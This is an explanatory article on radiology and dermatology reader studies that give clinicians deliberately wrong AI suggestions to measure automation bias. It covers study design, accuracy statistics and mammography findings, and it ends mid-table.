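# Reader studies with deliberately wrong AI suggestions in radiology and dermatology

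## What these experiments are and what they measure

In a reader study, several people, called readers, interpret the same set of medical images, for which the researchers already know the correct answers. Radiologists have long used such studies to compare imaging techniques. More recently, researchers have used them to study how advice from artificial intelligence (AI) affects clinicians' judgement, and some have deliberately made part of that advice wrong. For example, a radiologist looks at an image of a breast with cancer, the AI suggestion says the breast is healthy, and the researchers record whether the radiologist still finds the cancer.

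The reader gives a medical judgement, such as a rating of how likely disease is. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* distinguishes this from a survey in which clinicians report whether they like a product. Such opinions are a poor guide to the effect of wrong advice, since a reader can dislike a tool and still follow it.

### One reading session

Suppose a radiologist has fifty mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) to read. The workstation shows the first woman's images alongside the AI's suggestion, which may be a category, a percentage risk, a box around a suspicious spot or a combination of these. The suggestion may come from a real model, or the researchers may have written it and presented it as AI output. The radiologist studies the images, enters an answer and moves on, normally without learning whether it was right. Other readers work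 through the same cases in a different random order.

*Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for makers of detection software, gives an example in which readers give two answers per case. They first make the yes-or-no decision that a clinician would act on, such as whether to call the patient back, and then rate their suspicion on a finer scale.

To measure the effect of the advice, researchers also need an unaided reading, an interpretation of the same image without AI advice. They can get both readings in one sitting with a sequential design, in which the reader gives an answer, sees the AI's suggestion, and then keeps or changes the answer. This compares readers with themselves minutes apart, but the FDA warns that the second look also gives them extra time with the image, and that they may report too little on the first. A reader who has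 already committed to an answer may also want to defend it, and so be less easily swayed by wrong advice than one who saw the suggestion from the start.

In a concurrent design, the AI suggestion is available throughout the reading, and the unaided reading happens in a separate session. The FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions so that readers forget the images. Readers can read half the cases with AI and half without it in the first session, then swap in the second, which cancels out any effect of the session itself.

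In both designs, the AI assists the reader. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* lists two other ways to use AI in mammography. It can replace one of the two radiologists who read each examination, or sort examinations by expected risk before anyone reads them. Wrong-advice experiments examine the assistant role, which involves the most interaction between software and reader.

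Finally, the researchers compare every answer with the reference diagnosis, the best available account of what the patient had. Wrong advice is an AI suggestion that conflicts with this diagnosis. For a suspicious breast lump or mole, the reference is usually a biopsy, a tissue sample that a pathologist examines under a microscope. For a shadow on a chest radiograph, it may be a computed tomography (CT) scan, which shows the chest in slices. Patients who seem healthy rarely have a biopsy, so researchers rely on follow-up instead. In *Clinical Performance of Contrast-Enhanced Mammography Versus Breast MRI*, a lesion without a biopsy counted as benign if it stayed stable or disappeared over at least 24 months of follow-up imaging. A panel of experts can also decide the reference diagnosis, but the FDA does not want those experts to serve as readers.

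No reference standard is perfect, and an error in it can mislabel both the AI's suggestion and the reader's response. If a biopsy misses a cancer that the AI flagged, the researchers will record the correct warning as a false alarm and count every reader who followed it as misled. CT creates a different problem because it can reveal a nodule that is invisible on the radiograph. A reader who misses that nodule after the AI labels the radiograph "normal" had no evidence in the image to contradict the AI.

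### Three kinds of image, three decisions

The reader of a screening mammogram decides whether to recall a woman without symptoms for more tests. After a recall, the decision is whether to take a biopsy.

A chest radiograph, or chest X-ray, shows the ribs, heart and lungs overlapping in a flat image, so one structure can hide another. Readers may look for a single finding, such as a lung nodule that could be cancer, or for several, such as pneumonia, fluid around the lung and a collapsed lung. Depending on what they find, the patient may get a CT scan, treatment or no follow-up. Radiologists, emergency physicians and general physicians all read chest X-rays, so these images are well suited to comparing radiologists with other doctors.

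Skin images are either clinical photographs, which show what the naked eye would see, or dermatoscopic images, which are taken through an illuminated magnifier called a dermatoscope and show structures beneath the surface. The reader may have to either decide whether to remove a mole or name the disease from a long list of possibilities. In a naming task, wrong advice can swap one harmless rash for another, and researchers then measure the share of diagnoses that are correct.

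Mammography has a shared scale for the reader's answer, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), which the American College of Radiology (ACR) maintains. ACR's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) gives the categories as follows:

- 0, incomplete: the reader needs more images or earlier mammograms for comparison.
- 1, negative: routine screening continues; the likelihood of cancer is essentially 0%.
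- 2, benign: a harmless finding, with the same next step and the same likelihood as category 1.
- 3, probably benign: follow-up, typically after six months; above 0% and up to 2%.
- 4, suspicious: tissue diagnosis; above 2% and below 95%. Subcategory 4A runs up to 10%, 4B up to 50%, and 4C covers the rest.
- 5, highly suggestive of malignancy: tissue diagnosis; 95% or more.
- 6, known cancer: a biopsy has already proved it.

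*BI-RADS v2025* (Minichetti, Cereser and colleagues, 2026) notes that the newest edition kept the overall structure of the categories, so an older reader study can still be interpreted on the current scale.

The steps between categories differ in how much they affect care. Moving from category 1 to 2 changes nothing for the patient, while moving from 3 to 4 replaces a six-month wait with a biopsy. Advice that is off by one category can therefore be trivial or serious, and a study that reports only how many categories readers shifted doesn't show how those shifts would affect patients.

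Studies also differ in which answers on the scale they count as correct. The comparison of contrast-enhanced mammography with MRI treated categories 4 and 5 as positive and everything up to 3 as negative. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents (doctors in specialist training), grouped the categories as 1–2, 3 and 4–5, and counted an answer as accurate only if it fell in the same group as the true category. A reader who puts a harmless category 2 finding in category 3 is therefore correct under the two-way split but wrong under the three-way split.

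### Counting right and wrong answers

Most results are based on two proportions. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a reader calls diseased, and specificity is the share of disease-free cases that a reader calls disease-free. The invented counts below describe one reader who interprets 100 images without AI.

| Reader's answer | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 32 | 6 |
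| Disease-free | 8 | 54 |
| Total | 40 | 60 |

The reader found 32 of 40 diseased cases, a sensitivity of 80%, and cleared 54 of 60 disease-free cases, a specificity of 90%.

Now suppose the same reader sees the 40 diseased images again with false-negative advice, which misses disease that is present, and finds disease in only 24. Sensitivity has dropped from 80% to 60%. A paper could report this as a fall of 20 percentage points, as a fall of 25% (because 20 is a quarter of 80), or as a doubling of missed cases, from 8 to 16. Comparing two published studies therefore requires checking which kind of figure each one gives.

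False-positive advice reports disease that is absent. It can occur only on disease-free images, so the errors it causes lower readers' specificity. A study that tests only false-negative advice cannot show how readers respond to false alarms.

The example includes 40 diseased images, far more than ordinary screening would supply, since only a few women in every thousand screened have cancer. Such an enriched test set, with far more disease or far more AI errors than ordinary practice, keeps the experiment to a manageable size. Adding diseased cases does not by itself change sensitivity or specificity, because each is calculated from only one column of the table. It does change the share of positive answers that are correct, which is 32 of 38 in the table. Among 1,000 women of whom 5 have cancer, the same sensitivity and specificity would yield 4 detected cancers and about 100 false alarms.

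Readers may also change their behaviour if they notice how common disease is in the set of cases. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* therefore describes it as uncontroversial that, in a well-designed study, readers don't know which patients are ill or how common the abnormality is.

The FDA advises manufacturers against selecting cases by how the software performed on them, because their studies are meant to estimate a product's benefit. Researchers who study wrong advice deliberately enrich their case sets with AI errors, either invented or real, because a good model would otherwise make too few mistakes to analyse. Their overall accuracy figures therefore do not estimate how the same readers and software would perform in a clinic.

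In the laboratory, readers often see the image without the patient's history or earlier examinations, which removes some of the evidence that might have exposed a wrong suggestion. They also know that no patient's care depends on their answer. It is hard to tell from the answers alone whether that makes them more careless or more suspicious of the software.

### Following advice and refusing it

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice even when other available information shows that it is wrong. The idea predates current AI. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, traces it to studies of aviation and healthcare and quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues in which automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The same concern applied to older computer-aided detection, which searched mammograms for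 features that engineers had specified by hand.

A joint statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), divides the mistakes readers make when the AI is wrong into errors of omission and errors of commission. In an error of omission, the AI overlooks something and the reader fails to notice. For example, a radiologist sees no mark on the mammogram, looks no further and misses the tumour. In an error of commission, the reader accepts an incorrect AI output despite evidence against it, for instance by ordering a biopsy because the AI drew a box around normal tissue. A false negative can lead to either kind of error, because some systems display "benign" when they find nothing, while others display no mark. A reader who accepts the "benign" label despite signs of cancer in the image misses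 the tumour through an error of commission.

Working conditions probably affect how often this happens. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) links the related problem of complacency about automated systems to having several tasks compete for a person's attention. Brady and colleagues write that fatigue may strengthen automation bias in radiologists. Studies in which participants only read images in a quiet session may therefore underestimate how often this would happen at the end of a busy shift.

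Agreement with wrong advice does not prove that the advice caused the mistake. The simulation with radiology residents classed an answer as automation bias whenever it matched the AI's incorrect suggestion. Under that rule, all 16 missed cases in the worked example above would count as automation bias, although the reader missed 8 without the AI. Harm is the fall in accuracy under wrong advice compared with unaided reading of the same images, so it subtracts the errors readers make without the AI. A study with no unaided reading can measure how often readers agreed with the AI, but not how many mistakes the AI added.

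People also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey coined the term algorithm aversion for the habit of choosing a human forecaster over a statistical algorithm that predicts better. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* found that some scholars have since applied the term only where people can recognise that the algorithm is the better choice, while others apply it to any basic disapproval of an algorithm that might be superior. The strict sense is hard to apply to readers in an imaging study, who may have little idea how accurate the AI is, but researchers can still count how often a reader rejects correct advice and gets the case wrong.

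Rejecting correct advice reduces the gain, which is the rise in accuracy under correct advice compared with unaided reading of the same images. A radiologist who ignored the software would avoid being misled by its errors but would gain nothing from its correct advice, so resisting wrong advice is of little use by itself. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a better habit, calibrated reliance, in which the clinician forms a view first, treats the AI's output as one more piece of evidence and checks any disagreement.

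Anyone deciding whether to give clinicians such software will want to know how far accuracy falls when the advice is wrong, and whether experts resist wrong advice better than less experienced readers. They will also want to know how the harm from wrong advice compares with the gain from correct advice, given that a useful AI is right far more often than it is wrong.

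## Planting wrong advice and calculating the fall in accuracy

The size of the fall in accuracy depends partly on how researchers design the study. They choose where the wrong advice comes from, how often it appears, which images it accompanies and what readers are led to believe about the software. They also choose which readings to compare. In the worked example below, the fall is either 30 or 50 percentage points, depending only on that choice.

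### Where the wrong advice comes from

The simplest source of wrong advice is a sham AI, where researchers write the suggestions themselves and no software analyses the images. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, did this with 90 chest radiographs. A radiologist on the research team labelled each image "Normal" or "Abnormal" and deliberately made 12 of the labels wrong. With a sham AI, researchers control every error and can show the same image with a correct label to one reader and a wrong label to another.

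Invented errors may not resemble those of a real model. To create a false alarm, researchers have to guess which patch of healthy tissue software would wrongly flag as a tumour, and the guess may be too absurd or too convincing. They must also invent any explanation that accompanies the advice. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023), a senior radiologist drew heatmaps on mammograms to show which areas had supposedly influenced the AI.

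Researchers can instead run a working product and use the mistakes it makes. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* did so with a commercial system and the mammograms of 758 women. At the chosen threshold, the system missed cancer in 118 of the 379 women who had it and raised false alarms for 15 of the 379 who did not. These errors are realistic by definition, but there were nearly eight times as many misses as false alarms, and the researchers could not choose which images the system got wrong. A real model's errors may also fall on images that people find hard, so readers' low accuracy on those images does not by itself show that the advice misled them.

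A compromise is to run a real model, keep most of its output and reverse the answer on selected images. Most of the advice is then genuine, and the altered suggestions have the same format. However, the researchers have to change every part of the output that the reader sees. If the label switches from "malignant" to "benign" while the heatmap still highlights the tumour, the mismatch reveals the error.

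A model can also be systematically biased, meaning that it errs in the same direction for an identifiable group of patients or images. For example, it might call every lesion on dark skin benign. Readers can discover such a pattern, which scattered errors lack. Images from the affected group may be harder or easier to read than the rest, so the experiment needs unaided readings of the same images.

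A hospital that wants to know the effects of a particular product's mistakes should study that product's real errors. Invented or altered suggestions are more useful for studying how people respond to wrong advice in general, because they let researchers separate the effect of the advice from the difficulty of the image.

### How many errors, and of what kind

Experiments differ widely in how often the advice is wrong. At the high end, Patterson and Kunar (2024, *The message matters*) gave non-experts 300 mammograms with an aid that was wrong on a third of them. In the table, which compares their design with the three above, the absence of a warning counts as an all-clear.

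| Experiment | Wrong suggestions | Understated disease | Overstated disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein and colleagues | 12 of 90 (13%) | 4 | 8 |
| *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* | 133 of 758 (18%) | 118 | 15 |
| Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues | 8 of 30 (27%) | 4 | 4 |
| Patterson and Kunar | 100 of 300 (33%) | 10 | 90 |

More errors yield more data for the same reading time, but too many may lead readers to ignore the software. With this in mind, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues made 27% of their suggestions wrong. That figure counts each breast separately, so 8 of 30 suggestions were wrong, and 8 of the 15 women's examinations contained an error. Six of the errors were off by one BI-RADS category and two were off by two categories. The researchers reasoned that real software makes small errors more often and that many large ones would destroy trust.

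In a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 12 of 40 AI suggestions were wrong. Sánchez criticises the experiment because this error rate far exceeds that of systems in clinical use. Such a high rate exaggerates how often readers meet wrong advice, but not necessarily how strongly each wrong suggestion influences them. If readers notice the errors and become suspicious, the measured harm per wrong suggestion may even be smaller than it would be in clinical use.

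The overall error rate can also hide large differences in how often warnings and all-clears are right, so it is useful to calculate the accuracy of each. Patterson and Kunar made their aid correct 67% of the time to match estimates for older detection software, which range from 57% to 85%. Only 30 of their 300 images showed cancer, so 20 of the 110 warnings were right, compared with 180 of the 190 all-clears. A participant who noticed this would have had good reason to doubt the warnings and trust the all-clears.

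Studies need to report results for false-negative and false-positive advice separately. Researchers must also decide what false-negative advice looks like on the screen. In some of Patterson and Kunar's experiments, the aid displayed no message when it found nothing, and in others it displayed one such as "Cancer Absent". Participants missed fewer cancers when the aid displayed only warnings and used definite wording. Two studies could therefore plant errors on the same images but measure different harms if one displayed an all-clear and the other displayed nothing.

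Accuracy has more room to fall on easy images than on hard ones. If readers are right 95% of the time without AI, wrong advice can lower their accuracy by up to 95 percentage points, but if they are right half the time, it can fall by at most 50. Easy images also contain clearer evidence against the advice, however, so the fall may be larger or smaller than on hard images. Bernstein and colleagues planted errors on images that they thought radiologists would probably read correctly, and argue that this made the effect smaller. Their expectation fits the cancers better than the healthy cases. Without AI, readers missed the four cancers concerned in only 2.7% of readings, but they recommended an unnecessary CT scan in 51.4% of readings of the eight healthy radiographs.

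Researchers should judge how difficult the images are from a separate group of readers. If they instead choose images that their own readers got right in the unaided session, some of those answers will have been lucky. Accuracy would then fall at the second reading even without any advice, and the researchers would mistake that fall for harm caused by the wrong advice.

### What readers believe about the software

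Readers who know that the researchers have planted errors will look for them, so a cover story gives them another reason for the experiment. Bernstein and colleagues told radiologists that the study was comparing several AI programs for chest radiographs, with a new program in each AI session. This story also helps because an error that a reader notices in one session need not damage trust in the next program.

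The researchers also told readers that each program had an area under the curve above 0.85. This measure of accuracy runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfectly separating diseased from healthy cases, and for a yes-or-no output it equals the average of sensitivity and specificity. The claim was true of the sham program, which flagged 41 of 45 cancers and cleared 37 of 45 healthy patients, giving 0.87. To encourage effort, the researchers also said, falsely, that two of them would compare the readers' performance afterwards.

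An ethics board approved the experiment, and the researchers explained the deception afterwards. They excluded one of the six radiologists from the analysis because that person did not fully believe the cover story and correctly suspected that the experimenter might be studying the reader's own behaviour. The exclusion is defensible, but it left only five readers, and a suspicious reader may also be more likely to resist wrong advice. Researchers can guard against this by setting the exclusion rule in advance and reporting the results with and without the excluded readers.

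Instructions about the software can change the result. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, participants who received an explicit warning about the aid's drawbacks made fewer errors when it was wrong and missed no more cancers when it was right, though they still followed wrong cues to some extent. By contrast, in *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, the type of introductory tutorial had no significant effect on radiologists' assessments of CT scans. Small differences in wording may not matter, but readers can judge this only if the paper prints the instructions.

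Even if readers believe that wrong advice came from an AI, a fall in their accuracy doesn't show that they defer to AI in particular. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Researchers can also conceal the source. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI acted as first reader, and the second readers sometimes knew this and sometimes did not. They dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, seven when they knew the source and six when they did not. Those numbers are too small to rule out a difference, but the same design could test for one with more cases.

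Some experiments begin with correct advice to build trust. Dratsch and colleagues, as Sánchez recounts, showed ten mammograms with correct suggestions before a set of 40 that included errors. This imitates the experience of a clinician who has found a tool reliable, and it prevents an early error from undermining trust for the whole session. Without feedback, however, readers can only compare the advice with their own opinion, so the opening images have to be easy enough for them to recognise that it is right. A perfect start may also create more trust in the software than its accuracy justifies. The opening trials should be left out of the accuracy calculation because their advice is always correct.

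### Choosing the comparison

Suppose ten radiologists read 40 images, once without AI and once with it. The AI gives wrong advice on 12 images and correct advice on the other 28. The results below are invented.

| Images | Accuracy unaided | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 12 with wrong advice | 60% | 30% |
| 28 with correct advice | 70% | 80% |

The harm from wrong advice is the fall in accuracy on the images that received it. Readers were right on 60% of these 12 images before they saw any advice and on 30% with the wrong advice, a fall of 30 points. Comparing the two groups of images in the AI session gives a fall of 50 points, from 80% with correct advice to 30% with wrong advice, which overstates the harm.

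The other 20 points have two sources. Ten arise because the 12 images were harder, with unaided accuracy of 60% compared with 70% on the other 28. The other ten come from correct advice, which raised accuracy on the 28 images from 70% to 80%. The 50-point figure therefore adds a difference between the images and a benefit of the AI to the 30-point fall, wrongly counting both as harm from wrong advice.

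Researchers can also show correct advice on the same 12 images to another group of readers, or to the same readers in another session, and compare the results. If accuracy with correct advice is 75%, the fall is 45 points. Differences in difficulty no longer affect this figure, but it still combines the 30-point harm from wrong advice with a 15-point gain from correct advice. This comparison suits a hospital that already uses the software and wants to know how much its readers' accuracy depends on the software being right. A hospital deciding whether to introduce the software needs the comparison with unaided reading, because its alternative is to read without AI.

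Unaided readings take extra time, which is one reason to leave them out. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave AI suggestions to every group and varied the explanations or the introductory videos. Without unaided readings, that design can compare different explanations but can't measure how much wrong suggestions lower accuracy.

Counting only the answers that changed from right to wrong can also be misleading, because readers change some answers when they see an image again, even without advice. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, had five expert readers interpret the same mammograms twice under identical conditions. Median sensitivity was 70% both times and median specificity 82% both times, but agreement between the two sets of ratings was only 0.77, where 1 is perfect. Counting only right-to-wrong changes would have suggested a fall in accuracy, even though median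 sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. Subtracting the wrong-to-right changes from the right-to-wrong changes removes this problem and gives the same result as comparing the two accuracy figures.

### Who reads which image, and when

If the same 12 images carry wrong advice for every reader, any peculiarity of those images can affect the result. An unaided reading corrects for their average difficulty, but not for the chance that their appearance may make wrong advice unusually persuasive. With sham or altered advice, researchers can prepare a correct and a wrong version for each image and rotate them among readers. The FDA suggests a Latin square, in which every condition appears once in each row and column, as one way to organise the rotation.

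| Readers | Images 1–12 | Images 13–24 | Images 25–36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Unaided | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
| Group B | Correct advice | Wrong advice | Unaided |
| Group C | Wrong advice | Unaided | Correct advice |

In this design, each person reads an image only once, so nobody can remember an earlier answer. Half the advice would be wrong, which readers might notice, but adding 36 images that always carry correct advice lowers the rate to 12 wrong suggestions in 60, or 20%. However, different people provide the unaided and aided readings of each image, so researchers need enough readers to balance the groups and should assign them at random. Researchers cannot use this design with the unaltered output of a working product, which normally gives only one answer per image.

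The washout period, the gap between two sessions with the same images, was six weeks in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* and averaged almost four months in the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues. Both put the unaided session first. This keeps the AI's suggestions from influencing the unaided answers, but practice, boredom or a growing suspicion that disease is common can then look like an effect of the AI. Results for correct advice provide a partial check, because fatigue alone cannot explain why accuracy would rise on images with correct advice and fall on those with wrong advice. Swapping the order for half the readers is a stronger safeguard, although the FDA notes that two separate sessions add more random variation than two answers in one sitting.

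In a sequential design, readers answer before and after seeing the AI's advice, which shows exactly what each reader changed. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, radiologists revised the nodules they had found in 27 of 140 assessments and their follow-up recommendations in 12. Recording the recommendations shows whether a change of opinion would have altered the patient's care. The FDA suggests withholding AI on a random fraction of cases, and telling readers which ones only after they have answered, so that they don't hold back on the first answer.

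Readers may also choose whether to see the advice. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* compared an aid that appeared automatically with one that participants could choose to consult. The automatic aid led to fewer missed cancers (26% vs. 32%) but more false alarms (30% vs. 17%). When advice appears only on request, as in the study by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, the analysis should include images for which readers didn't request it. Readers probably ask more often when they are unsure, so excluding those images would leave an unusually difficult set.

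### Why few images give wide intervals

Ten radiologists reading 12 images with wrong advice produce 120 readings, but these readings are not independent. Almost every radiologist may misread the same faint tumour, and one trusting radiologist may follow nearly every suggestion. Because the researchers also want to draw conclusions about other radiologists and patients, they have to treat both the readers and the cases as random samples from larger populations.

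For a design in which everyone reads every image, the uncertainty of the measured harm is roughly

variance = *a*²/*R* + *b*²/*C* + *e*²/(*R* × *C*)

Here *R* is the number of readers and *C* is the number of images with wrong advice. The harm varies between readers with a standard deviation of *a* and between images with a standard deviation of *b*, and *e* is the standard deviation of the remaining variation in single readings. If *a*, *b* and *e* are 15, 30 and 50 percentage points, the approximate 95% confidence interval around the harm is as follows.

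| Readers | Images with wrong advice | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | ±21 points |
| 1,000 | 12 | ±17 points |
| 10 | 48 | ±13 points |

With ten readers, the 30-point harm in the worked example could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 51 points. Adding 990 readers would barely narrow this range, because the study would still contain only 12 examples of wrong advice, so *b*²/*C* would stay the same. Quadrupling the number of images would narrow it much more. Treating the original 120 readings as independent would give a margin of about ±11 points, half the correct width.

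Bernstein and colleagues planted false alarms on eight healthy radiographs, and five radiologists remained in the analysis. When they read those images without AI, their estimated false-positive rate was 51.4%, with a wide confidence interval of 19.4% to 82.3%.

Suitable statistical methods are well established. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, for example, used the Obuchowski–Rockette method, an analysis of variance that treats readers and cases as random. According to *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, the most efficient design for a given number of readers and cases has every reader see every case under every condition. The paper also covers split-plot designs. One type uses different readers for each condition, which suits a comparison of residents with specialists because nobody can belong to both groups.

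Having few readers is also a problem. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, a systematic review, found a median of six readers per study, and 69% of studies had fewer than ten. A confidence interval describes the uncertainty from sampling but assumes a representative sample, so it can't correct for using volunteers from one hospital who may differ from radiologists elsewhere.

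### How study conditions change reading

To test the effect of ordinary clinical conditions, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms with known diagnoses, half of them showing cancer, into a hospital's screening work. They spread the cases over nine months, so the share of cancers rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, they missed 12% of the cancers. Their false alarm rate was also higher in the laboratory, 27% compared with 20%, although that difference could have been due to chance.

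People seem to need less evidence to call an image abnormal when disease is common. The experiment cannot fully separate this from the effect of knowing one is in a study, because prevalence and setting changed together. Evans and colleagues explain that varying the two separately is impractical, because clinicians would notice if half their screening patients had cancer, and a laboratory session at 1% prevalence would require thousands of normal images.

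A similar shift appeared in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*. The original screening radiologists had achieved 61% sensitivity and 98% specificity on the mammograms. In the laboratory, where half the women had cancer, other radiologists reading without AI reached 81% sensitivity and 67% specificity. They were not told the proportion, but the authors think they gradually sensed it. With AI, specificity rose to 86%. Since it had been 98% in the original screening, this apparent benefit may have come from the AI correcting a problem that the test set had created. The two groups also differed in that the original radiologists could see biopsy histories and reported symptoms.

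Studies differ on whether radiologists find more disease, or are more accurate overall, in the laboratory than in the clinic. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine experienced radiologists read the same mammograms in both settings, and in the clinic they performed better and differed less from one another. Soh and colleagues found reasonable agreement between clinical reports and test-set readings, especially when readers had earlier images for comparison, with signs of higher sensitivity in the test sets. They suggest that radiologists did better in the clinic in previous studies because they had computer aids or extra images there that they didn't have in the laboratory.

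Harm is the difference in accuracy between two laboratory readings, so a shift that affects both equally cancels out. Readers may still respond to advice differently than they would in a clinic. A reader who expects cancer in every second image has more reason to question a false all-clear than one who expects it in a few women per thousand. An enriched test set may therefore understate the harm from false-negative advice and overstate the harm from false alarms. Researchers could test this with the method of Evans and colleagues by attaching wrong advice to planted cases, which would not endanger a patient.

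### Checklist for a published figure

- Which two readings did the authors compare? Only unaided reading of the same images gives the harm.
- How many different images carried false-negative advice, and how many carried false-positive advice? The total number of readings is no substitute.
- Does the confidence interval allow for variation among both readers and images?
- Did the errors come from a real model, and how did the authors choose the affected images? The systematic review of multireader studies found that only 18 of 34 studies with selected cases explained the selection.
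- Did every reader get wrong advice on the same images?
- Did readers see the advice before or after their first answer, and did all of them do the unaided session first?
- What did the authors tell readers about the software's accuracy, and did they exclude anyone who saw through the cover story?
- How common were disease and wrong advice in the test set, and how often was each type of message correct?

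## Mammograms: what happened when the advice was wrong

Wrong advice misled mammogram readers before the current generation of AI. In the early 2000s, British researchers tested R2 ImageChecker, a computer-aided detection program that marked possible signs of cancer on a printed copy of each mammogram. Fifty readers interpreted 180 cases with and without the program. On average, the program did not significantly change their sensitivity or specificity.

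In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) wanted to know what readers did when the program missed a cancer. The trial contained too few misses to tell, so they assembled a new set of 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer. The program had missed 20 of these cancers, marking only the wrong places on 11 and nothing on the other nine.

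Twenty readers who had taken part in the trial interpreted the new set with the program's marks and found only 52% of the cancers. The researchers couldn't tell whether the program had misled the readers or the cancers were hard to see, so they recruited 19 other readers to interpret the same cases without it. The table gives the share of correct decisions in each group.

| Cases | With software | Without software |
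|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers, marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| 9 cancers, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| 12 healthy cases with marks | 92% | 87% |
| 18 healthy cases without marks | 94% | 88% |

The largest difference, 25 percentage points, is on the cancers without any marks. The software may not have caused all of it, because the two sets of readings came from different people, who were not randomly assigned. The readers with software also did worse on the cancers that it had marked correctly and recalled fewer healthy women, which would make sense if they happened to be more reluctant to recall anyone. Subtracting the nine-point difference on correctly marked cancers, as a rough allowance for this, leaves 16 points for the unmarked cancers and four for the wrongly marked ones. This allowance is uncertain because the nine-point difference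 was not statistically significant.

Six senior readers looked at the cancers again, this time knowing where each one was, and from their ratings the researchers concluded that six cancers were probably invisible on the mammogram. Without those six, readers found 33% of the unmarked cancers with software and 54% without it. The 21-point gap is nearly as large as before, but it is based on only five images.

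Readers had reason to find a blank printout persuasive. ImageChecker placed about two marks on the average case, so readers saw frequent false alarms and had reason to discount the marks. A case without marks was rarer and more informative. In the original trial, each set of 60 cases included one or two unmarked cases with cancer and six to 11 that were healthy. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked cases had cancer. Nobody told the readers that the software had become less reliable, and some didn't notice. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought that it had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful because fewer of them were distracting.

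Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways a missing mark could lead to a missed cancer. Readers may search less thoroughly, or they may notice something odd and dismiss it because the software did not mark it. The manufacturer never intended readers to use the program in the second way. The instructions told readers to examine the films before looking at the marks, so those who complied would already have finished their own search.

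### An average that hid opposite effects

Some of the same researchers later reanalysed the original trial, in which each reader had interpreted every case with and without the software. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (2013), Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues measured the difficulty of each cancer as the share of readers who missed it without the software. They measured each reader's skill as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for someone who recalls women at random and 1 for someone who makes no mistakes. They then used a regression model to estimate the chance that a reader of a given skill would recall a cancer of a given difficulty, with and without the software.

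With the software, the 44 less skilled readers found slightly more of the 45 easier cancers, with their detection rate rising by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). The six most skilled readers found fewer of the 15 harder cancers when they used it, and their detection rate fell by 14.5 percentage points (3.4 to 25.7). An analysis of all the readers together had shown no significant effect.

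The result for the skilled readers needs some caution. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the cutoffs between skill groups after seeing where the estimated effect changed from positive to negative. They also used the same unaided readings to identify the most skilled readers and to provide the baseline for comparison, so anyone who had a lucky unaided session could enter the top group and then appear to get worse with the software. They considered this unlikely because skill was not significantly correlated with sensitivity, but a p value of 0.08 doesn't rule it out.

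The fall also can't be attributed entirely to wrong advice, because the software had correctly marked four of the 15 harder cancers. When the researchers analyzed the correctly marked and missed cancers separately, observed sensitivity did not change significantly in either group. Their analysis is better evidence that an average showing no effect can conceal harm than it is of how much harm a missing mark does.

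### Suggestions with the wrong BI-RADS category

ImageChecker marked places on the image for the reader to interpret, whereas a system that suggests a BI-RADS category also supplies a conclusion. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a purported AI of this second kind. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. RSNA, the journal's publisher, gives the group sizes in its announcement, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), which also shows that the display included a heatmap.

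| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings, correct advice | Correct ratings, wrong advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

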